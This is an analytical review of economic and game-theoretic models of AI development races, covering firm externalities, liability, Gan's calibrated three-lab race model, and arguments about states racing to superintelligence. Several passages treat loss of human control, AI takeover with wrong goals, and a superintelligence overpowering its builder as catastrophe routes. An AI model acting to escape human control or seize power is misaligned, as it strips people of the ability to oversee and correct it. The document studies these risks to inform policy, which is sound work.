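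In the paper's numerical example, the chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind is 20 percent. That is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. Half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. A planner who wants the best outcome for society waits, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is of the disastrous kind. By the paper's formula, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. If the old technology improves at 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves at 2.6 percent and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8 percent.

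Faster progress delays adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A fast-growing technology also has much of its value in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small share of it. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the sector's output, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

Private firms do the same calculation but count only the damage to themselves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a disaster that costs society five times a sector's output costs the firm about 2.2 times that output. Under their formulas, with the slower growth rate, the firm in the most dangerous sector adopts after about 31 years, when society would prefer it to wait about 43. The model includes no rival, so the 12-year gap comes entirely from the externality. A tax can correct the firm's choice, but it would have to start at about 99 percent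 of that sector's output and would still be 16 percent after 40 years. Firms may also adopt in the wrong sectors first. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

In the example, even selfish firms don't use the new technology at all for about 18 years, because it starts out no better than the old one and a disaster would cost them at least their whole output. Real companies, by contrast, began using generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release in 2022. They may have seen larger gains, expected to bear less of the harm, or thought the danger smaller, but the model gives no way to tell which. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values that matter are hugely uncertain and that readers should interpret their conclusions with caution.

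Jones studies a starker choice, in which a single decision-maker for all of humanity chooses how long to run an AI that raises incomes by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The AI should run until a year of life is worth more than 10 years' worth of consumption, the ratio of those two rates. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 years' worth. People value their lives more as they get richer, and how much more depends on their risk aversion.

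| Risk aversion | Years the AI should run | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the AI should not run at all in any of these cases. Jones calls both figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show the tradeoff.

In a second model the danger comes all at once, and AI may also save lives. With risk aversion of 2, the largest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9 percent if AI only makes people richer. It rises to 29 percent if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, while longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

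Jones's models have no firms and so no externality, but they show that reasonable views of how much risk to accept can range from none to a third. One reason he mentions for preferring the lower end is that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse. He also notes that the poor should be more willing to take such gambles than the rich, who gain less from extra income. By that reasoning, wealthy executives who expected only an ordinary share of the gains would be more cautious than the public.

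### Benefits that developers don't capture

The cures and higher incomes in Jones's models would go mostly to people other than the developers. If others gain *B* when the firm moves faster, the firm is too eager only if

*H*/*L* > *B*/*G*.

The left side is the ratio of the harm the firm ignores to the harm it counts, and the right side is the same ratio for benefits. In the example, *H*/*L* is about 167, so the firm is too eager unless its six-month head start is worth more than about $330 billion to other people. The benefits might be that large if they, like the harm, include lives. At $10 million a life, $330 billion is the value of saving 33,000 lives, and a product that brought forward a major medical advance might do that.

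*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) makes the same comparison. It proves that a single firm deploys too eagerly only if the ratio of the total harm to the harm the firm pays for is more than 1 plus the consumers' benefit per dollar of profit. If consumers gain $4 for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a fifth of the harm it causes, and a law that made it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. The ideal liability is therefore less than full compensation for accidents the firm can afford to pay for.

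Two competing firms may deploy a technology too early or too late. In one model, each firm can deploy now or test privately and deploy later. The first to deploy keeps a larger share of the market, but early deployment also reveals whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Because the firms' technologies are similar, each firm can learn about its own from the other's experience.

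A race to the bottom occurs when tests are good and the first mover's advantage is large. Suppose each technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two is one half, private tests are perfect, and an unsafe launch costs as much as a safe one earns. Launching early then loses money on average and reveals nothing that the tests wouldn't. If the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, both firms wait. If it keeps 80 percent, each firm does what it expects the other to do. If it keeps 90 percent, each launches early regardless of what the other does, although both would earn more if both waited.

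The opposite happens when tests are weak and the technologies are alike. Suppose both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. Tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. The paper's formulas give these payoffs, with A's first.

| | B deploys now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys now** | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.16 |
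| **A waits** | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.07 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, because it can learn from the rival's launch without risking its own. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms wait, although both would earn more if they deployed together.

The result is an objection to the idea that competition always speeds firms up, but it applies to a limited set of harms. "Too late" here means later than would maximise the two firms' joint profits. In the case in the table, society also prefers early deployment only if the harm from an unsafe system is less than about 1.2 times the total benefit of a safe one in a single period. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm is very large and the firms weigh the two periods about equally, society does best when both wait. The value of learning also depends on a firm being able to withdraw a dangerous system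 after one period. That may be possible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it is much less plausible for a system that has helped someone release a pathogen, and impossible for one that has killed everyone.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint, models firms that improve their systems over time and compete to release first, without learning from rivals. These firms always release before the socially best date. The two papers' results differ because a firm in the other paper's model can profit from watching its rival fail. Some learning of this kind probably happens in AI, since firms can study each other's released products, but nobody has measured whether it slows them down.

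### Pollution, finance and the argument without them

Acemoglu and Lensman call the firms' neglect of social damage a "textbook externality". The usual textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river and leaves the people downstream to suffer the damage. A more recent example is the 2008 financial crisis, when governments paid to rescue many banks that had kept the profits from risky lending. I suspect that much of people's confidence in the argument about AI comes from these cases, because the algebra alone doesn't rule out that developers move too slowly.

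The cases show that firms often ignore harm that falls on others, and that courts and reputation can fail to correct this for years. But the same textbooks contain a case that points the other way. Firms do too little basic research because most of its benefits go to other people, which is a common reason for governments to subsidise it. AI development is a kind of research, but it may also harm others as pollution does. Someone who reasons from precedent has to decide which of the two it resembles more, and the pollution cases don't settle that question.

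The financial crisis is also a less clear example than it seems. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers lost heavily when his large shareholding in the bank became almost worthless, so misjudgement of the risk must explain part of what happened. If AI developers are making the same kind of mistake, heavier liability would help less than the externality argument implies, because they would still underestimate the chance of facing the penalty. Outside testing of their systems would then be more useful.

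The core of the argument is solid even without these cases. Courts today can collect only what a company has, so shareholders of a firm worth $300 billion have no financial reason to treat a $50 trillion catastrophe as worse than one that bankrupts the firm. Most people also care more about themselves than about strangers, so developers probably give too little weight to the harm from the worst outcomes.

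That conclusion does not by itself show that developers are moving too fast. For that to follow, the share of the benefits they fail to capture must be smaller than the share of the harms they ignore. This seems likely if the catastrophe would kill many millions of people and moving faster only brings better software sooner, but doubtful for ordinary product faults. Moving faster must also add more than a negligible amount of danger, and the history of rivers and banks has no bearing on whether it does.

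## A calibrated race model and where its numbers come from

The externality argument needs a figure for how much danger extra speed adds, and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supplies one. In the paper's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to complete the last stretch of development before AI surpasses human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting every lab's research would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6 percent. The model takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs and calculates the other two figures.

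### How the model works

The "takeoff period" begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. This computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do.

1. Capability grows with the square root of the computing power in capability research, so four times the computing power doubles the pace. Better models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the period.
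2. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which keeps protecting every later model.
3. The hazard rate of a catastrophe, here a loss of human control over AI, is (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*). The term *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and *k* is the danger of each further step up. Both rise with capability.
4. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

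Delay therefore gives safety knowledge longer to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month".

Each lab chooses once, at the start, what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. A lab's payoff is

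(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *Πp*),

where *T* is the date it finishes, *r* is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, *B* is what it keeps whether or not it wins, *Π* is the prize for commercial leadership and *p* is its chance of winning that prize. A head start raises *p* by an amount that depends on a number *κ*, the contest sensitivity. At Gan's value of *κ*, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. The contest is thus much milder than winner-take-all.

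### Two reasons to hurry

A lab accepts another month of delay if the month cuts hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required cut a hurdle. Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so they lose only a month's discounting and the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab has a higher hurdle because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals' stakes, and because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

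The racing hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end. For three labs and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
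| Head starts don't affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan uses the middle rows to divide the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the last 27 percentage points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders.

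The two orders give different results because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the better odds of winning, and 8.25 is three times 2.75. There is therefore no unique way to say how much of the race is due to the contest. The average is a reasonable convention, but someone who remembers only "over 90 percent" will conclude that the externality hardly matters, although removing it alone would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half.

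### The origin of each number

Four of the inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The post proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. The group made up the assessors' numbers "for the sake of example" and writes that it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to align AI.

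| Number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Worked example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Worked example |
| Number of labs | 3 | Worked example |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | Worked example, but for a different policy |
| Research share of racing labs | 50% | Imposed |
| Prize's share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed |
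| Doubling time of computing power | 6 months | Assumed |
| Safety knowledge gained per month | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% |
| Contest sensitivity *κ* | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | Result |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | Result |

The 40 percent deserves the closest look because it determines how much a month of safety research is worth. In the blog post, it is the risk that remains under the whole system of assessors and caps. The AI Futures Project expects that system to provide more time and also to push companies towards safer designs, closer monitoring and better internal controls. Gan assigns the same 40 percent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual 5 percent share, and says that this is a modelling assumption. If part of the drop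 from 75 to 40 percent would come from these changes in company practice, the model overstates how much delay reduces risk.

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so there is no independent figure to check the chosen value against. The choice matters a great deal. In Gan's calibration, if developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

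The 50 percent research share has better support from real companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares it with estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, though this includes free users and safety work. The result is not very sensitive to the research share. If labs race at 75 percent instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 79 percent, and removing the contest first still closes about 92 percent of the gap.

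Gan uses judgement in place of precedent, and the model contains only a few numbers from that judgement, without the reasoning behind them. A reader who doubts the 75 percent can't find the doubtful step in the model, because the number already reflects the AI Futures Project's views about alignment.

### Why the model doesn't predict a race

In the calibration, when labs put half their computing power into capability research, one more month of delay would cut hazard by about 8.3 percent. For labs to choose this pace, each month they save must be worth that much to them. Discounting and the externality account for only 0.75 percentage points, so Gan sets the contest's strength, *κ*, as a residual to account for the remaining 7.5.

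That inference leaves out another explanation. All the labs in the model agree that racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leaders of real labs think the chance is 10 percent, then by Gan's calculation a month of delay at the 50 percent share would cut hazard by only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that comes from discounting and the externality. The labs would then go at least as fast without a contest. The same research share could therefore come from fierce competition among labs that fear catastrophe or from ordinary impatience among labs that think it unlikely, and the model can't be used to tell which.

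The share of the gap that closes when Gan removes the contest first depends heavily on this one judgement.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Gap closed by removing the contest first |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 11.8% | 0% |

Gan treats 25 percent as a cautious lower case. In that case the contest's share, averaged over the two orders, is 44 percent, so the externality matters more. In the other checks, which vary one input at a time, removing the contest first closes between 83 and 96 percent of the gap. But in nearly all of those checks Gan refits *κ* so that labs choose the research share set for them. The checks therefore show that the split between contest and externality is stable if there is a race, but they could not have shown that there is no race.

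To predict one, Gan would need an accurate value of *κ* from outside the model, perhaps from how many customers a lab has gained by releasing a model earlier than its rivals. If *κ* is half of Gan's figure, racing labs put 8 percent of their computing power into research, takeoff lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it is double, the research share reaches the model's ceiling of 95 percent, takeoff lasts under 15 months and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. The number of labs matters as much. With two labs the research share is 11 percent, and with four or five it is 95 percent. Gan's assumption of three labs is also open to dispute, since five AI developers signed the September accord alongside the chip maker Nvidia.

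### Results that don't need the numbers

Some of Gan's results are algebraic and would hold even if every figure in the calibration were wrong. The simplest is that a racing lab's hurdle is higher than the common rule's for any positive *κ*, *π* and *r*. A higher hurdle implies faster development only if the value of a month rises as labs do more research, which is true in the main scenario but not in some others.

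**More labs raise each lab's incentive to race.** Each term in the hurdle grows with *N*. A newcomer shrinks the fraction of the hazard that each lab counts and adds a rival whose customers the others can win. But the proof assumes that a new lab adds nothing to the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so the same hazard is divided among more labs. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, Gan's alternative formula gives a hurdle of about 8.0 percent for four labs, slightly lower than for three. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs could cause a disaster.

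**One lab's restraint does less than a common rule.** A lab that slows down removes only its own part of the hazard directly, and its rivals have no reason to slow as far as it did. In the calibration, if one lab drops to the common rule's research share, the other two cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the lab itself, since the chance would have been about 61 percent if its rivals had not reacted. Under other conditions, they might have sped up. For small acts of restraint, Gan shows that rivals slow down only if *Π*/*B* is larger than *N*(*N* − 2). Three labs with a prize of 3*B* are exactly at this threshold, and with four labs the same prize would make rivals go faster.

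Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. This result follows from the model's assumption that labs choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so the threat of a renewed race can sustain restraint. Gan lists the lack of such responses among the paper's limits.

**Immediate open publication removes the race.** If every lab published every capability finding immediately, all would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move everyone's finishing date and everyone's hazard by the same fraction, 1/*N*, so the fraction cancels and the lab weighs danger against delay exactly as it would under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what others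 publish. A lab that secretly withheld a finding would regain its head start, so this solution needs enforcement too.

### Where the fit fails

For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each month spent beside a given model is more dangerous, and going faster shortens that exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks when labs put 16 percent of their computing power into research and declines after that. At 50 percent, a lab that speeds up a little then adds less danger for each further month it saves, so it wants to speed up again, while a lab that slows a little wants to keep slowing. The 50 percent share is therefore worse for a lab than any nearby share, and labs would jump to the ceiling or almost stop.

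According to Gan, median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model run from 9 to 18 months, so this case is not unusual. The failure also does not rule out racing in a short takeoff. If Gan keeps *κ* at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs in the model facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their computing power into research.

The fit also fails if the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, where the contest's share in the table above reaches zero. Labs would then exceed 50 percent without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent for such outcomes. Gan replies that those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for the model should be higher. That is fair, but deciding how much higher requires another judgement.

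The fit would fail in a third way if the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause were above about 49 percent, rather than the borrowed 40. So if the assessors' other safeguards were responsible for only nine points of the drop from 75 to 40 percent, Gan's account of how the labs came to race at 50 percent would no longer work.

### What the 69 months and 6 percent take for granted

The common rule's results depend on extrapolating far beyond the calibration. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause makes later models 2.8 times less dangerous. At that rate, 69 months of safety research makes them about 380 times less dangerous. The most important question is whether safety research can keep up that rate for almost six years without running short of good ideas or needing stronger models to study. The 40 percent figure is not evidence on this.

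Computing power also has to keep doubling. By month 69 each lab would have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start, which is why 0.06 percent of it can be enough to complete takeoff. If computing power stayed constant and full-speed takeoff still took 18 months, the same share would take more than 40 years. Investors would seem to have little reason to keep paying for such growth while capability research had almost stopped, unless customers wanted the extra capacity, but the labs' payoffs leave out customer revenue.

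Leaving out revenue from customers also affects the race model. Gan acknowledges that a lab free to choose its own safety share would move customers' computing power into safety, because serving customers earns the lab nothing in the model. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe therefore depends on holding the safety share at 5 percent. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan applies the same takeoff model to a single regulated lab. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Safety and speed compete less directly when the lab can take computing power from customers.

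The common rule also leaves out rivals abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and doubts that domestic rules alone could gain much more time than that. Gan's table includes a version in which the rule may delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months. The period then lasts 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. For American labs acting without China, this makes the gap between racing and coordination 28 percentage points instead of 69. The smaller gap seems the better headline figure because it keeps to the scenario that the other numbers came from.

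### The verdict on the White House Accord

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose how much computing power to use for capability research and does not change the incentive to hurry.

The accord's audits could still reduce risk by making labs put more into safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Racing labs would cancel part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75 percent, the most that the remaining computing power allows. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the gain by going faster. This is the risk compensation described earlier, and these estimates of its size depend on the same calibration.

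The verdict depends on the assumption that an audit changes safety effort but never speed. In the model, an auditor can't delay a training run or a release, and Gan says that the model doesn't measure how well the accord's monitoring and oversight would work. If a system had to pass an audit before a company could continue, the audit would limit speed, whatever the accord's text said about pace. Without penalties, though, a company that failed an audit could carry on for now, and on that reading Gan's conclusion is right even without the calibration.

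## The argument that states must race to superintelligence

Gan's common rule would bind only American labs, and people often object to such rules on the grounds that China would then take the lead. This is a race argument about states, and it mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task.

### The case for a national race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case from four premises. Applied to superintelligence, they are roughly as follows.

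1. A state could build superintelligence soon.
2. The first state to control it gains a decisive advantage, enough to dominate every other state.
3. Each state's security depends on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, a state that holds back risks domination and gains little, so restraint looks irrational. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

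Premises 1 and 2 are claims about technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that premise 2 requires military capability to jump so quickly that rivals couldn't keep pace. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which rests on a country's ability to strike back after an attack, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. This dispute is about sensors, oceans and missiles, so history can't settle it. The nuclear precedent doesn't favour racing, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

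The picture of states in premises 3 and 4 draws much more on the Cold War. It treats each of two great powers as a single rational actor, caught in a security dilemma in which the steps one takes to feel safe make the other feel less safe. In the United States, however, companies build the most capable models, and they have commercial reasons to want government support and light regulation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. If they are right, the claim that the United States must race may partly reflect what some American companies want.

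### An argument from the racer's own premises

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race would still be self-defeating, for three reasons.

If an American project could end China's ability to defend itself, a rational and well-informed China would have reason to stop the project before it finished, by cyberattack, conventional strike or even a limited nuclear strike. The United States could escape this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or China expected to win the race. But the argument for racing already assumes that rivals understand the stakes. A project of that size would be hard to hide, because outsiders could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff.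 And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

A system able to overpower the world's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, and this assumption makes loss of control more likely as well as more serious. The advantage would be decisive only if capability rose too fast for anyone to copy, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

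Superintelligence would give the company, project leader or agency that controlled it the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A hurried and secret project could end the democracy that racers often say they want to protect.

This form of argument needs no precedent because it starts from premises the opponent already accepts. Its proponents need to show only that someone who believes superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage should also expect these dangers, not that superintelligence resembles the atomic bomb.

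Katzke and Futerman's argument shows little if the premises of the case for racing are false. If superintelligence arrives gradually and several states keep up with one another, the case for racing fails, but so does much of the reason to expect a preventive attack, and their argument does not show that hurrying would be dangerous. They accept that a state might seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and they do not argue against that policy. Their argument also has less force against a government that values dominance for its own sake, since they assume that states want only to survive.

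Their positive claim, mentioned earlier, is that the contest is a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (Their printed table gives this ordering only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for any state that thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to hold back too. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

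Another example in their paper, however, supports building. The United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with survival would then build. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. As in the earlier stag-hunt table, it would need less confidence if racing were more dangerous, so how good inspections must be depends on how dangerous racing is, which nobody has measured.

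Katzke and Futerman do draw on history when they argue that states could make an agreement work. They cite arms control research, which finds that treaties are rare partly because inspections reveal military secrets. Treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not widely used across the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet these conditions, although they admit that AI in general does not. I am less confident, because companies train their most capable models partly to sell them, and an inspector might struggle to tell when an ordinary commercial model had become a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman also note that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

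### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues at the American think tank RAND model the choice as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at baseline is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or a war.

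Accelerating alone therefore improves a country's prospects by

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which both accelerating and both staying at baseline are equilibria. The table below uses illustrative values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so the gain is 2. The middle columns give one country's payoff at baseline, then its payoff from accelerating.

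| Cost to each country if one accelerates | Cost to each if both do | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 5 | Both accelerate |
| 4 | 4 | 6 or 4 | 0 or 2 | Both accelerate, or neither does |
| 40 | 40 | 6 or −32 | −36 or −34 | Both accelerate, or neither does |
| 4 | 8 | 6 or 4 | 0 or −2 | Neither accelerates |

The first three rows follow RAND's assumption that one reckless country causes the whole danger. As in the earlier example of two firms building AGI, the danger then gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival accelerates, even when the disaster is twenty times as large as the gain from speed. The last row changes only this assumption. If a second accelerating country adds more than 2 to the damage, a country does better by staying at baseline even when its rival accelerates, and the race disappears. Abraham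 and colleagues list this possibility among the model's limitations.

They conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. This is a weaker claim than the "prisoner's dilemma" in their title, because they don't estimate *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*, and so can't say which game the United States and China are playing. A larger catastrophe also changes the game. In a coordination game, a country should stay at baseline if its confidence in its rival's restraint exceeds the gain from accelerating divided by *c*. This threshold is 50 percent in the table's second row and 5 percent in its third.

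The report also includes a version with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. A threat to race forever after any breach can then sustain restraint, much as it does for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. If the ordinary returns are the same at either pace, then by RAND's formula even the countries in the first row can hold back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a single round is below 50 percent. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, so slow detection or a sudden burst of progress could break an agreement that would otherwise last.

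Abraham and colleagues mention nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals recognising a common danger, but their mathematical model doesn't use these examples. The model assumes that each country acts as a single decision-maker and directs its own companies, which simplifies the American case considerably.

### When the catastrophe drops out

The finance scholar David Tan starts at a later point, when the race is under way and each state expects the other to deploy AGI if it doesn't. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a successful AGI is worth *V* to the state that deploys it. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*. A disaster costs each state *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two options are worth:

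- deploy first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- let the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so a state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. Without pressure from a rival, it would wait until *V* exceeded (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". With *π* = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, a state facing a rival deploys once AGI is worth more than 2. Without that pressure, it would wait until AGI was worth more than 22, or 42 if it also counted the other state's losses. If *D* doubles to 40, the first threshold stays at 2 and the other two rise to 42 and 82.

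Tan contrasts the AGI race with the Cold War. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first survives, so waiting is worth about zero. With the same numbers, a first strike makes sense only if victory is worth at least 22, and this threshold rises as war becomes more destructive. The same formula applies to a state that deploys AGI without a rival. The nuclear standoff and the AGI race differ only in what happens if a state waits.

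The result therefore holds only if the rival would deploy anyway. Tan acknowledges this, saying that the RAND model describes the decision before a race begins, while his own model assumes the rival will accelerate.

In the model, distrust of a rival's competence strengthens the incentive to deploy. Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With *D* = 20, each would deploy to keep the rival from going first, even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Fear of disaster then speeds up deployment. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize. With the numbers above, closing the gap would require giving the loser about 48 percent of the prize. Rival companies might sign such a contract, but that is a lot for hostile states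 to promise each other.

### Whether anyone else is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant the premises of the argument for racing at first, but then dispute two of them. They argue that the downsides of racing are larger than its supporters admit, that winning may not bring domination, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, offers most of the benefits at much less risk.

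Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. These are a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that breaks down society, and a gradual handover of power to machines. The routes rest on different assumptions, so refuting one does not refute the others. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent. The list alone is not evidence that racing raises these risks. To reach that conclusion, they assume that racers give up some safety for speed, but the size of that tradeoff has not been measured.

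They concede that a state may be justified in racing if its opponent is certain to race. But they think this certainty is implausible, and point out that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. If the United States raced because it expected China to, it could cause China to race.

Rendall and colleagues also write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd behaviour for a government in a race for survival.

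I find this evidence useful but limited. It is about AI and the actual rival, as premise 4 requires. But a secret programme would leave little public trace, and a race between companies might not look like a race between weapons laboratories. Using the nuclear arms race as the yardstick is also an appeal to precedent, and a state could be racing without resembling the United States in 1944. The evidence weakens the claim that China is certainly racing, and Tan's cancellation depends on that claim.

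Rendall and colleagues mainly argue that a race has three separate dangers. A state could lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They describe defeat and war as familiar dangers from past arms races, and loss of control as a new one. The Cold War comparison omits this third danger because missiles had no goals of their own. Someone who reasons only from past arms races will therefore consider the danger of losing the race but overlook the danger that the winner's system will be uncontrollable.

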